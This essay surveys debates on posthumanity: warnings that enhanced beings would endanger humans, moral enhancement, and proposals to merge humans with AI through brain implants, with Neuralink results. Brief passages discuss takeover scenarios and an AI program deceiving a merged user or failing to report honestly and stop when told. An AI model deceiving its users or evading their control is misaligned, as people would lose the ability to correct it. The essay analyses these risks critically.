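The phrase "if C" can also be read in more than one way. Suppose scientists find convincing evidence that no computer can be conscious. Anyone who had relied on the largest of Bostrom's estimates would have to give up nearly all the expected value they had assigned to the future. Reading "if C" as "on learning that C has happened" would make this discovery an existential catastrophe, which seems wrong because the discovery destroys nothing. Greaves illustrates the point with a dictatorship that is secretly permanent. The catastrophe is the takeover, and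 the public's later discovery only reveals it. She therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which changes the probabilities only to reflect what an event would bring about. Evidence about computers does not make them unconscious, so on this reading finding it is bad news but not an existential catastrophe.

Under a definition based on expected value, a human world that never becomes posthuman need not count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future, and suggest the origin of life as a past example. Greaves lists human enhancement and friendly advanced AI among possible future ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that under Bostrom's definition, which compares humanity with the best it could become, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe. They find it more natural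 to think in terms of events than non-events, and Greaves says much the same about a humanity that never settles space. On this view, people who simply never became posthuman would have missed a great improvement without suffering a catastrophe, but a government that made a likely posthuman future impossible could still have caused one.

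## The warning that posthumans would endanger humans

In 2002, Bostrom listed a permanent bar to posthumanity among the existential disasters. That same year, three lawyers in Boston and Chicago proposed an international ban on one of the main routes to it. They expected posthumans to enslave or kill ordinary people, unless ordinary people killed them first. In his paper on posthuman dignity, Bostrom distinguishes this fear from the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade the people who did it. Critics of enhancement in the early 2000s often held both fears, but the two call for different evidence, because a posthuman might be degraded without harming anyone else, or live very well and still be dangerous.

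### Joy's proposal to give up some research

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had raised the alarm two years earlier in the magazine *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always considered this science fiction, but he now believed that computers powerful enough to make it real could exist by 2030.

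Joy described several ways in which humans might lose their place without any malice from machines. One came from Moravec, who compared robots to the North American mammals that wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Another came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in one passage of his manifesto. In one future it describes, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until turning them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines, no longer needs anyone else's labour,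 and can exterminate the rest or keep them like domestic animals.

Joy did not think people could escape the danger by merging with machines. He doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and he rejected Moravec's picture of robots as humanity's children. He also wrote that if genetic engineering divided humanity into "several separate and unequal species", it would threaten the equality that democracy rests on. But his main worry about genetic engineering was a deliberately designed plague, and his main worry overall was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, an organism or a nanoscale machine could copy itself, and a small group might need only knowledge to make one.

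Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He modelled this on the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which preceded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Joy admitted that robotics and genetics, being mainly commercial, would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, and that companies and individuals would resist the loss of privacy. Vinge had argued that a country that forbids such work merely lets another get there first. Joy answered that, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, nobody now faced an implacable enemy. He thought that habit, desire and the economic system were driving the race,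 and that people could still change course.

When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's forecast, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is probably true, but people can also get used to losing control.

### Fukuyama on equal rights

*Foreign Policy* magazine asked eight writers to name the idea that most threatened humanity's welfare. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) chose the transhumanist movement in his essay *Transhumanism*. He thought gradual change was part of the danger, because people might "nibble at biotechnology's tempting offerings" without noticing the moral harm.

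Fukuyama's argument starts from the history of rights. The American founders declared all men equal in 1776 but left out women and black people, and it took long political fights to establish that being human is enough for legal equality. In Fukuyama's view, that principle depends on a belief that everyone shares a human essence, which matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. He had called this essence "Factor X" in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). Transhumanists propose to modify it. Fukuyama asked what rights enhanced people would claim, what rights they would have compared with those left behind, and whether anyone could risk not following them. He expected most citizens of poor countries to have no access to the enhancements.

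Fukuyama also argued that good traits depend on bad ones. People who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, he wrote, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. If he is right, removing a fault may also remove a virtue. That is a reason to be cautious about changing emotions, but it has little bearing on making people resistant to cancer.

Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, replied that the argument about rights assumes that a human essence exists, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubted the first assumption but concentrated on the other two. He argued that it would be wrong to deny moral status to a conscious, morally responsible visitor from space only because she was not human. Fukuyama could define the essence broadly enough to include her, for example as the capacity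 for moral agency, but then a better memory or a longer life would not remove it. Bostrom added that equality before the law has never required equal abilities.

In his 2005 paper, Bostrom points out that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and he argues that one group's gain need not be another's loss. This is a good answer to the claim that posthumans could not deserve equal rights, but a weaker answer to the worry that posthumans would deny equal rights to humans. The groups he cites won their status partly through strikes, boycotts and wars, which gave them leverage over the people in power. Ordinary humans might have no such leverage over much abler posthumans and would have to rely on their goodwill. That goodwill might be limited, just as most people still eat animals even though humans have come to care more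 about them.

### The treaty and the conflict argument

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, turned the worry about rights into a forecast of genocide. They drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, requiring countries to outlaw any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos or reproductive cells deliberately altered in an inheritable way, and barring them from signing with reservations. United Nations delegates had just begun preparing a treaty against reproductive cloning, and Annas (2002), in *Cell division*, reported strong support from countries as different as Brazil, Uganda, China and Germany. The three lawyers hoped to use that agreement to bring other biotechnology under control. The UN talks produced only a non-binding declaration, in 2005.

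Annas and colleagues saw altering the human species as a danger to all of its members, and they wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Under a ban, anyone who wished to alter the species would first have to persuade the world to change the law. They thought that only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide, and that the United Nations was the only candidate. They allowed that cloning might be justified if a catastrophe made everyone sterile.

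1. Cloning leads people to alter the cell nucleus before they use it, in order to have "better" children instead of copies.
2. If the alterations succeed, a new species or subspecies of humans emerges.
3. Its members see ordinary humans as inferior, even as savages, and therefore as fit for slavery or slaughter.
4. Ordinary humans see the posthumans as a threat and, if they can, kill them first.
5. Because genocide is a predictable possibility, species-altering experiments are potential weapons of mass destruction, and an unaccountable genetic engineer is a potential bioterrorist.

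Each side's fear would increase the other's. Posthumans who had never thought of attacking might do so if they learned that humans were planning a strike, which could start a war that neither side wanted.

The authors were surer of some steps than others. They called the attempt to make better children inevitable and contempt for ordinary humans likely, but said only that a pre-emptive strike might happen. If each of the first four steps has an even chance, given the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of one in sixteen. Bostrom replied that a war between humans and posthumans is not the most likely outcome. But nobody should accept a one-in-sixteen chance of genocide for the sake of cleverer children, so his reply has force only if the probability is far lower or if a ban would do great harm, for instance by preventing parents from sparing their descendants diseases.

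The claim that a new species would emerge is the weakest step in the argument. Bostrom expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with everyone else. The first modified children would be born into ordinary families, with unmodified parents and probably unmodified cousins. They would start to form a separate species only if they and their descendants stopped having children with other people, and a better memory would not cause that. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. His experiment, which led to a third birth in 2019, did not create a new kind of human, though the treaty would have forbidden it and a Chinese court sent him to prison for it.

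Separation could still happen slowly for social reasons. The biologist Lee Silver, whom Annas and colleagues cite, predicted that parents competing on their children's behalf would eventually divide humanity into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Equal access would prevent this, but Annas and colleagues dismissed it as "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their figures, fewer than ten percent of people could get contemporary medical care. They also cite Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic enhancement, who argued that a treaty, their proposed remedy, would be unenforceable because every country would gain by breaking it and capturing the market.

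### Whether the danger comes from species or from power

In a hypothetical city of a million people, two groups each have 20,000 members. Members of the first carry an inherited change to their chromosomes that means they can have children only with one another, but they are otherwise average. Members of the second are ordinary Homo sapiens who had implants fitted as adults, and the implants make them so capable that they soon run the banks, the police and the power grid. Only the first group resembles a separate species, and it is more likely to suffer a massacre than to commit one. The group with implants could enslave the city, but the proposed treaty would ban only the creation of the harmless group with altered chromosomes.

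The conflict argument does not depend on a species boundary. People have committed every known genocide against members of their own species, and the ruthless elite Kaczynski described controlled the machines but had no enhancements. A boundary could still make violence more likely, because it would end mixed families, mark out an enemy, and weaken the appeal to common humanity on which Fukuyama and the three lawyers base human rights.

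Bostrom's main reply addresses unequal power. He argued that modern societies already contain people of very different abilities, and that laws and institutions stop the strong from enslaving the weak. The tallest ninety percent of the population could together kill the shortest tenth, but they do not. The example shows that a group able to kill another won't necessarily do so, but height is an unusually reassuring case. Tall people have short children and short friends, have no common interests as a group, and depend on short people's work. Rich, enhanced families who lived in the same districts and relied on machines for labour would have fewer of these reasons for restraint. Courts and police, too, can protect the weak only while they can overpower the strongest group or its members choose to obey.

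Bostrom accepted that his reply has limits. He wrote that anyone creating a being so capable that it, or a small group like it, could take over the planet would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations. He also thought a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than not launching it. The selfish upload in his 2002 paper poses the same danger. He and the treaty's proponents therefore largely agreed that posthumans could be deadly in the most extreme cases. They disagreed about gradual enhancement, and about whether to ban it because of where it might lead.

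Torres has since shifted the warning from genetics to AI. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) criticizes *AI 2040*, a scenario in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AI systems. Torres objects that supporters of such futures have not thought about how the transition would unfold, since almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital posthumans in charge, and predicts that people would resist the handover violently. The essay presents this prediction as "a descriptive hypothesis", not a recommendation, and Torres endorses only debate and persuasion as responses.

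In this version, violence could follow even if the posthumans despised no one and the AI systems were as benevolent as their designers hoped, because people would be fighting over who rules rather than how well they rule. However, Torres asserts the near-unanimous opposition without measuring it, and people can dislike a change without taking up arms against it. The prediction also fits a sudden handover much better than Kaczynski's slow drift into dependence, in which people may never realise that they have something to resist.

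### Three official views of enhancement

While these writers argued about genocide, the American government was sponsoring work on enhancement as a source of national strength. In December 2001, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Its report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, came out in 2002. In the excerpts given by Nordmann (2004), in *Converging Technologies*, contributors forecast fast, direct links between brains and machines that would transform factory work, control cars and "ensure military superiority". One imagined a new sense that would let a person take in a whole book at once. They also expected control over human genetics to bring great benefits, and thought a widespread consensus on the ethical issues would form "in the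 process".

The promise of military superiority complicates the hope that enhancement will make the world safer. If a government funds brain interfaces to stay ahead of its rivals, the rivals have a reason to fund them too, creating the kind of race Joy feared. Under this plan, people would also come to agree about ethics only as the technology arrived, too late to decide whether anyone should build it.

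*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by George W. Bush's President's Council on Bioethics, examined drugs and genetic techniques that people might use to have better children, perform better, stay young or feel happier. The Council worried largely about how these techniques, if they worked, would affect people's character and their respect for what they had not chosen or made. Its chairman, the bioethicist Leon Kass, had already written that complete technical mastery of human nature would turn man into "a contented cow", and had cited *Brave New World* as a warning. Bostrom answered that the novel's characters are not posthuman, since the state has deliberately stunted most of their minds. Fukuyama was also a member of the Council, and Bostrom reported that transhumanists complained its prestige was being used to promote a bioconservative agenda.

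The European Commission asked 25 experts to consider the same technologies, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. Their reply to the American report, submitted in July 2004, proposed engineering "for the mind and for the body" instead of engineering *of* the mind and body. They would favour a system that monitors a patient's health, or surroundings that make it easier to reach a good decision, but not an electronic implant that raises intelligence. They also recommended strictly separating the technologies' development in Europe from military ambitions for them. However, they warned that either kind of engineering could lead people to surrender freedom and responsibility to a mechanical world that acts for them.

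The experts questioned the assumption, shared by enthusiasts and critics, that everyone would want or need a brain implant because it gave an advantage over people without one. Fukuyama assumed much the same when he asked whether anyone could risk not following. If most people turned out not to want implants, the rest would face less competitive pressure to get them.

The report expressed the group's views and not necessarily the Commission's, but it had some influence. *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, by Coenen, Rader and Fleischer, describes a September 2004 conference in Brussels that opened public discussion of the report. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later European project, much of the debate in EU-funded research drew on the group's work and adopted its criticism of the "post-humanist overtones" of the American initiative.

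### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Three years later, Nordmann (2007) criticised the whole debate, including the opponents of enhancement. *If and Then* describes how people start with a technology that might be possible, drop the "if", and conclude that its consequences demand attention now. One of his examples concerns ageing. If people could ever stop ageing, they would reasonably have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some advocates conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

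The treaty argument fits this pattern closely. It starts with a condition, "if it succeeds", followed by a new species and a war, and ends with the claim that a genetic engineer working today is a potential bioterrorist.

Nordmann gave several reasons for refusing to reason in this way. It relies on credulity, because people on both sides make a technology seem more certain by debating its ethics. It also wastes ethical concern, which he considered scarce. Philosophers discussed machines that read thoughts, while far fewer people asked about the electrodes surgeons were already implanting, which changed patients' movements and moods. His most ambitious reason was that nobody can form a clear idea of an improved humanity, because people can judge improvements only from their present point of view. He said that one can imagine playing the piano like Glenn Gould, but not what it would mean for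 the whole species to be better than itself.

Nordmann also rejected the argument that enhancement merely continues what people have always done. The American magazine Reason had made that case against Fukuyama, claiming that humans began to free themselves from biological limits when an ancestor first sharpened a stick to kill an animal. Nordmann answered similar claims by saying that agriculture and plumbing do not change human limits but make the world easier for limited beings to live in. The distinction is useful but not always clear, because a vaccine changes the body itself, yet he counted it among technologies that help vulnerable people do more with limited means.

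The best reply to Nordmann is that an unlikely outcome can deserve attention because it would be terrible. Treaties take years to negotiate, and if a society waits until a technology works, its owners may already be too powerful to regulate. Nordmann contrasted enhancement with global warming, where scientists and governments first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. That order makes sense when a trend gives decades of warning, but a self-replicating organism might not give that much time to respond.

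Some of Nordmann's examples have also aged badly. He mocked a workshop on brain-computer interfaces whose participants noted that paralysed patients' communication rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and projected that it might match natural speech by 2020. That did not happen, but by 2023 research implants were decoding attempted speech at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Nordmann was right that the implants do not read thoughts, since they pick up signals for moving the mouth and tongue. His AI example has aged worse. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this argument to creationists' demand for equal treatment of an unproven doctrine, but since 2023 lawmakers have treated advanced AI as a current issue.

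Nordmann thought people could identify the futures worth discussing by checking whether they "underwrite currently funded research", because a vision that attracts money already affects the present. Several of the largest AI companies now say they are trying to build superintelligence, so by his test their plans are a proper subject for ethics. A war between genetic species still fails the test, since nobody is known to be funding an attempt to create one.

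## Enhancing humans or merging them with AI to reduce the risk

Brain-computer interfaces easily pass Nordmann's funding test. According to figures in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), three companies in the field raised about $1.1 billion between June 2025 and January 2026. Founders of two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, have also described merging with AI as a way for humanity to survive it. The idea behind this is older than either company. Annas and colleagues feared a catastrophe and wanted to stop people from altering the species. Others with the same fear saw the unaltered species as the problem, and thought that if dangerous technology was coming anyway, someone should improve the people who would use it.

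### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer could by itself make the world more dangerous. Their paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, starts from the observation that harming is easier than helping. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people, but few will ever have the chance to save several. Science increases people's power to do both. As knowledge spreads, more individuals become able to cause what Persson and Savulescu called ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up. They therefore wanted research on moral enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical methods that strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness.

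The book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) traces the problem to evolution. Human moral feelings developed in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about relatives, neighbours and the near future, and a thousand deaths don't move them a thousand times as much as one. Voters with such feelings are reluctant to make sacrifices to limit climate change, since most of the benefit goes to strangers.

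Suppose one person in ten million would end the world if given the means. A population of eight billion would contain 800 such people. If a moral enhancement that always works reached a random 99 percent of the population, about eight of them would remain unenhanced, and one may be enough. A voluntary programme would do worse, because people who want to end the world are unlikely to sign up. Persson and Savulescu saw this difficulty and concluded in 2008 that safe moral enhancement, if developed, should be obligatory, like education. But unenhanced people would have to choose the treatment and enforce it, a circularity that Persson and Savulescu acknowledge in their 2012 book.

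The philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 that a treatment to make people more moral would take away the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little merit. Persson and Savulescu replied that kind people already find cruelty almost impossible, and nobody calls them unfree. Their reply seems right for a treatment that makes people care more about others, but not for one that only blocks certain choices.

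No treatment of either sort exists. The hormone oxytocin was an early candidate because an experiment had linked it to trust, but in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that it made Dutch men favour their own group, and in 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues failed to reproduce the original effect on trust. A later proposal uses software instead of drugs. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes designs for a moral adviser that would monitor a person's brain and surroundings, warn of bias or tiredness, and work out what the person's own values imply. It points out that the adviser's maker could program it to steer users towards the maker's interests. Some of these designs also need an AI that reasons about morality better than any human and can be trusted to do so honestly, and building one would already solve much of the problem that enhancement was supposed to help with.

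### Wiser guardians

In "Ship of Fools" (2009), the philosopher Mark Walker proposed creating posthumans, arguing that humans are not wise enough for the technology they will soon have. He compared giving up the dangerous technologies, developing them while leaving human nature alone, and using technology to create wiser and more virtuous beings. He thought the last option was risky but offered the best chance of saving civilisation.

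Walker's argument is comparative, so a critic has to show that posthumans would be more dangerous than ordinary people with engineered viruses, not just that they might turn out badly. The selfish upload in Bostrom's 2002 paper suggests how that could happen, since the first posthuman might gain the new abilities without the virtue. Walker's proposal also depends on producing good character deliberately, which nobody knows how to do even in ordinary humans.

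Whole brain emulation seems to offer a shortcut to machines with good values, because the copy of a decent person would start out decent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether to hurry emulation so that it arrived before AI. He noted in its favour that people might understand emulations better than an artificial design, that emulations would inherit human motives, and that the transition might be slower. If emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than biological ones, they could do a century of work on AI safety in about five weeks, but they could also use that speed to make AI more powerful.

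Bostrom raised two problems with developing brain emulation before AI. Half-finished research on emulation might let engineers borrow the brain's methods without copying any particular brain, producing an AI that was neither human nor well understood. And even if emulation came first, someone would probably build AI afterwards, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. If going directly to AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries a 10 percent risk, the emulations would have to reduce the later risk from AI to about 11 percent just to keep the total risk at 20 percent.

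This has become less urgent. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

### Smarter humans and a halt to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the assumption that AI will arrive whatever anyone does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they called for an international halt to work on superintelligence. They doubted that today's researchers could make it safe even with more time, and suggested using the halt to raise human intelligence. They hoped that much smarter people would be better at solving the problem and at noticing when they had not solved it.

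The most developed enhancement method is choosing among embryos by their genes, which critics say revives eugenics. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that picking the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points on average, with a much better genetic predictor than existed then. That gain would raise the share of children who score above 145 from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 80. Using the predictors available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points, which would raise the share to about 1 in 430. Repeated selection or direct gene editing might produce larger gains, but with greater risks to the children.

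Time is a serious obstacle. A child conceived in 2027 will be 25 in about 2052, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expect superintelligence within five years, according to Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is why they want a halt, but it would have to last for decades unless someone found a way to make adults smarter. Persson and Savulescu's warning also applies, because cleverer people would be better at building a forbidden AI in secret. In this plan, the halt would provide most of the protection, and enhancement would be a way to eventually end it.

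### Altman's and Musk's case for merging

Altman was already co-chairman of OpenAI when he published a short essay in 2017 about what he called the merge. In Altman's *The Merge*, he predicted that unless humanity destroyed itself first, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen. He expected conflict if two species both wanted to be dominant, since only one could be. A merge was therefore "probably our best-case scenario", and everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another. Otherwise humans might serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system.)

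Much of this follows Vinge's reasoning about amplified humans, but Vinge worried that an amplified human might be more vicious than a machine. Altman's argument about two species has a related weakness. Humans are one species and have fought each other throughout their history, so joining two kinds of mind would not by itself end a conflict. The mutual care Altman mentions would end it, but an AI could care about people without being joined to them. It is hard to see why an AI that didn't care would accept a slower partner. Hudson (2017) observed in *We're not in the merge* that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring humans along.

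Defenders of merging can answer that this objection imagines a finished superintelligence deciding whether to let people merge with it. If humans and AI grew together from the start, there might never be a separate AI to persuade. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on merging keeping pace with AI, and companies already sell AI systems that work for hours without human involvement.

Another argument for merging is political. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* warns that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and concludes that humans will need breakthroughs, including a faster merger with machines, to keep their grasp on the world. This may appeal to people who fear a world government more than AI, at least if the interfaces themselves would not strengthen such a government.

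Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, has given a more specific mechanism. He said in 2019 that even a benign AI would leave humans behind, and that a fast enough link to the brain would let them go along for the ride. He argues that people take in a great deal of information through their eyes but send it out very slowly, by moving their fingers or mouths, so a computer would have to wait a long time, relative to its own speed, for each human sentence. If the output were thousands of times faster, human wishes could guide the AI continuously, and it might come to work as another layer of the brain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, recorded in 2024, Musk expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. Erler and Müller remark that the details of how this would make anyone superhuman are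 much less clear than the ambition.

### What the human part would control

Suppose a woman and an AI program act as one system. She makes one decision a second, and the program can take a million steps in that time. Her link to the program carries 10 bits a second, about the rate of a person using a mouse, so with each decision she can choose one of 1,024 options.

A person merged with an AI program could insist on approving every step. If the program took a million steps a second and she needed a second to approve each one, a task it would finish alone in a day would take about 2,700 years, assuming she never slept. She could instead approve a million steps at a time. The merged system would then run at half the speed of a rival with no human in it, and she would be relying on a summary the program had written and choosing among options it had picked. Or she could give it goals and let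 it work unsupervised. Whether she got what she wanted would then depend on whether it had understood the goals and was pursuing them. She would therefore still face the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI do what people intend, just as she would with a separate program.

With a megabit link, the program would receive 100,000 times as much data from her brain, but she would still make one decision a second. The extra bits would describe her hesitations, moods and half-formed wishes. A program trying to serve her could use them to catch a misunderstanding before she had put it into words, but one with other aims could use them to deceive her more effectively.

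*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a paper in *Neuron* by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, runs at around 10 bits a second, although the senses gather about a billion. This suggests that the fingers are not the bottleneck. If thinking itself is that slow, a faster connection to a computer would mostly carry something other than thoughts. Musk could reply that an implant might pick up mental activity that never reaches behaviour. That's possible, but such activity is not yet a decision, and a machine that acted on it could act on wishes the person would have rejected a moment later.

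A better defence of merging is that a person can stay in control while making few of the decisions. The head of a large company approves only a tiny fraction of what its employees do, but a single veto can matter more than many routine decisions. This works for the company because the employees think at about the same speed as their boss and mostly share ordinary human motives, and because auditors and courts catch some of those who cheat. It could work for the woman too, if her program reported honestly and stopped when told, but its developers would have to build it to do so because the cable would not make it do either.

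Bostrom raised several doubts about implants in *Superintelligence*, before Musk founded his company. He cited the risks of infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes, and thought a healthy person could get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body. Surgery has probably become safer since then, but a paralysed patient still has far more to gain from an implant than someone who can use a phone. Bostrom also pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, so input is hardly the bottleneck. Musk's emphasis on output answers that point, but it faces the difficulty that people think slowly.

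Bostrom's most technical reason for doubt was that brains do not store ideas in a common format. Each person's neurons represent "justice" or "Tuesday" in their own way, so an implant could not simply copy a thought into another brain or a computer. Machine learning has partly overcome this problem for movement. Software can learn what a patient's neurons do when she tries to move a cursor left, and she can watch the cursor and correct it. An abstract belief produces no similar visible result that could be used to check the software's interpretation.

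The computer scientists Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed merging among many other proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey published online in 2014. They asked whether enhanced people would remain human or whether competition would gradually change them into something else. If the biological part of a merged system is the slowest, those who rely on it less will tend to outcompete the others, and eventually little of it may remain. A law could require every system to keep a human in charge. Governments would have to enforce it even on people who preferred to run AI on its own, yet merging was supposed to be the option for a world that could not enforce limits on AI.

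### Whether the merged person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider asked in *Artificial You* (2019) whether people who merged with AI would survive the process. Supporters of merging usually assume something like Moravec's view that a person is a pattern. Schneider pointed out that a computer could copy the pattern while the original brain was still alive. There would then be two people, and they could not both be the original person, so having the same pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person.

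A supporter could add that the pattern must also continue without a break in space and time. Under that condition, a person could survive gradual replacement of the brain but not ordinary uploading, where the pattern jumps from a skull to a machine. Enhancement is a problem even when it is gradual, because its purpose is to change the pattern. Someone who doubles her memory, replaces her way of reasoning and deletes her bad habits may have stopped existing along the way, and nobody has a principled way of saying at what point. Schneider recommended being humble about the metaphysics and cautious about having the surgery.

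One reply comes from Parfit, who argued that survival in the strict sense matters less than people think. He thought that having someone continue a person's memories, plans and affections may be about as good as survival, even if that someone isn't the same person. Those who accept this can worry less about merging, but it doesn't address the other possibility Schneider raised, that the artificial parts might not be conscious at all.

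Her argument applies to the deep merging that would be needed to keep up with a superintelligence, not to an implant that only moves a cursor. If such merging ends a person's existence and leaves behind a capable being with the same values, it might still protect the rest of humanity, but it would not save that person. If everyone did it, the remedy would amount to replacing humanity, which needs a different defence.

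### Surveillance and tyranny

A brain-computer interface that can read a person's wishes could also detect disloyalty. *A New X-Risk Factor*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that such interfaces could make a permanent global dictatorship more likely, because a regime able to detect or alter dissenting thoughts could survive most of the threats that have ended past dictatorships. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe under most definitions, so a tool meant to reduce one risk could increase another.

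Some of the milder uses have already been tried. Erler and Müller report that Chinese schools tested headbands that were supposed to show teachers how well pupils were concentrating, and that several industries are interested in monitoring employees' brain activity to make them more productive. They add that a malicious outsider might hijack a device. One reply to these worries is that the cheap devices work badly. Critics question whether the headbands measure brain activity reliably, and even a good reading of attention might not show whether a pupil is concentrating on algebra or on a phone. Erler and Müller think security standards and manufacturer liability could deal with some of the dangers, and they think it unlikely that anyone will force civilians to have invasive implants in the near future.

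Today's implants record from small areas of the brain, usually ones that control movement, and cannot detect a political opinion. That protection would weaken if the technology became what advocates of merging want. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that many researchers are trying to read from and write to many parts of the brain without major surgery, which few healthy people would accept. Broad coverage and easy fitting would also make the devices more useful to a secret police force. Buntz (2025), in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, quotes Altman as saying that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that "maybe" he wants the device to be read-only. A read-only device could not plant an idea, but it could still be used for surveillance.

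### What the devices do in 2026

Neuralink's brain implants have had impressive medical results. Noland Arbaugh, whom a 2016 accident had left paralysed from the neck down, received the first one on 28 January 2024. Vance writes in *The Merge* that a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, and that the implant sends their signals wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh had previously operated devices with a stick held in his mouth. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a dossier drawn from the company's publications, says that some of the threads later retracted, and that after Neuralink made changes the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. One of them, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. The company reports no serious adverse events related to the device.

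Neuralink had 21 participants worldwide in late January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The seven in Britain all had surgery at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026 the company counted more than 30 participants. It then announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that this does not approve the implant itself, which remains experimental. Musk had promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, in a post quoted by Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, but the company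 has so far implanted its device in a few dozen people.

Other groups work on speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports a *Nature Medicine* study of a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He used a speech implant on his own every day for two years, with 99 percent accuracy, and works full time.

Data rates for brain implants need careful interpretation. In a standard test, the user clicks a highlighted square in a grid. A correct choice among about 1,000 squares carries about 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means roughly one correct click a second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives the rates of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study, which the best Neuralink users have now clearly beaten. Some have also typed up to 40 words a minute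 by imagining finger movements. The company Paradromics claims a far higher data rate in *Think Fast*, but its benchmark measured how well an implant could identify sounds played to sheep. This tests the hardware's capacity and doesn't measure how fast a person can express choices.

| Measurement or forecast | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Three volunteers at Stanford, 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | 8 to 10 |
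| One Neuralink participant in his first week | More than 10 |
| Paradromics' implant on its own benchmark | More than 200 |
| Musk's hope in 2024 for about 2029 | 1,000,000 |

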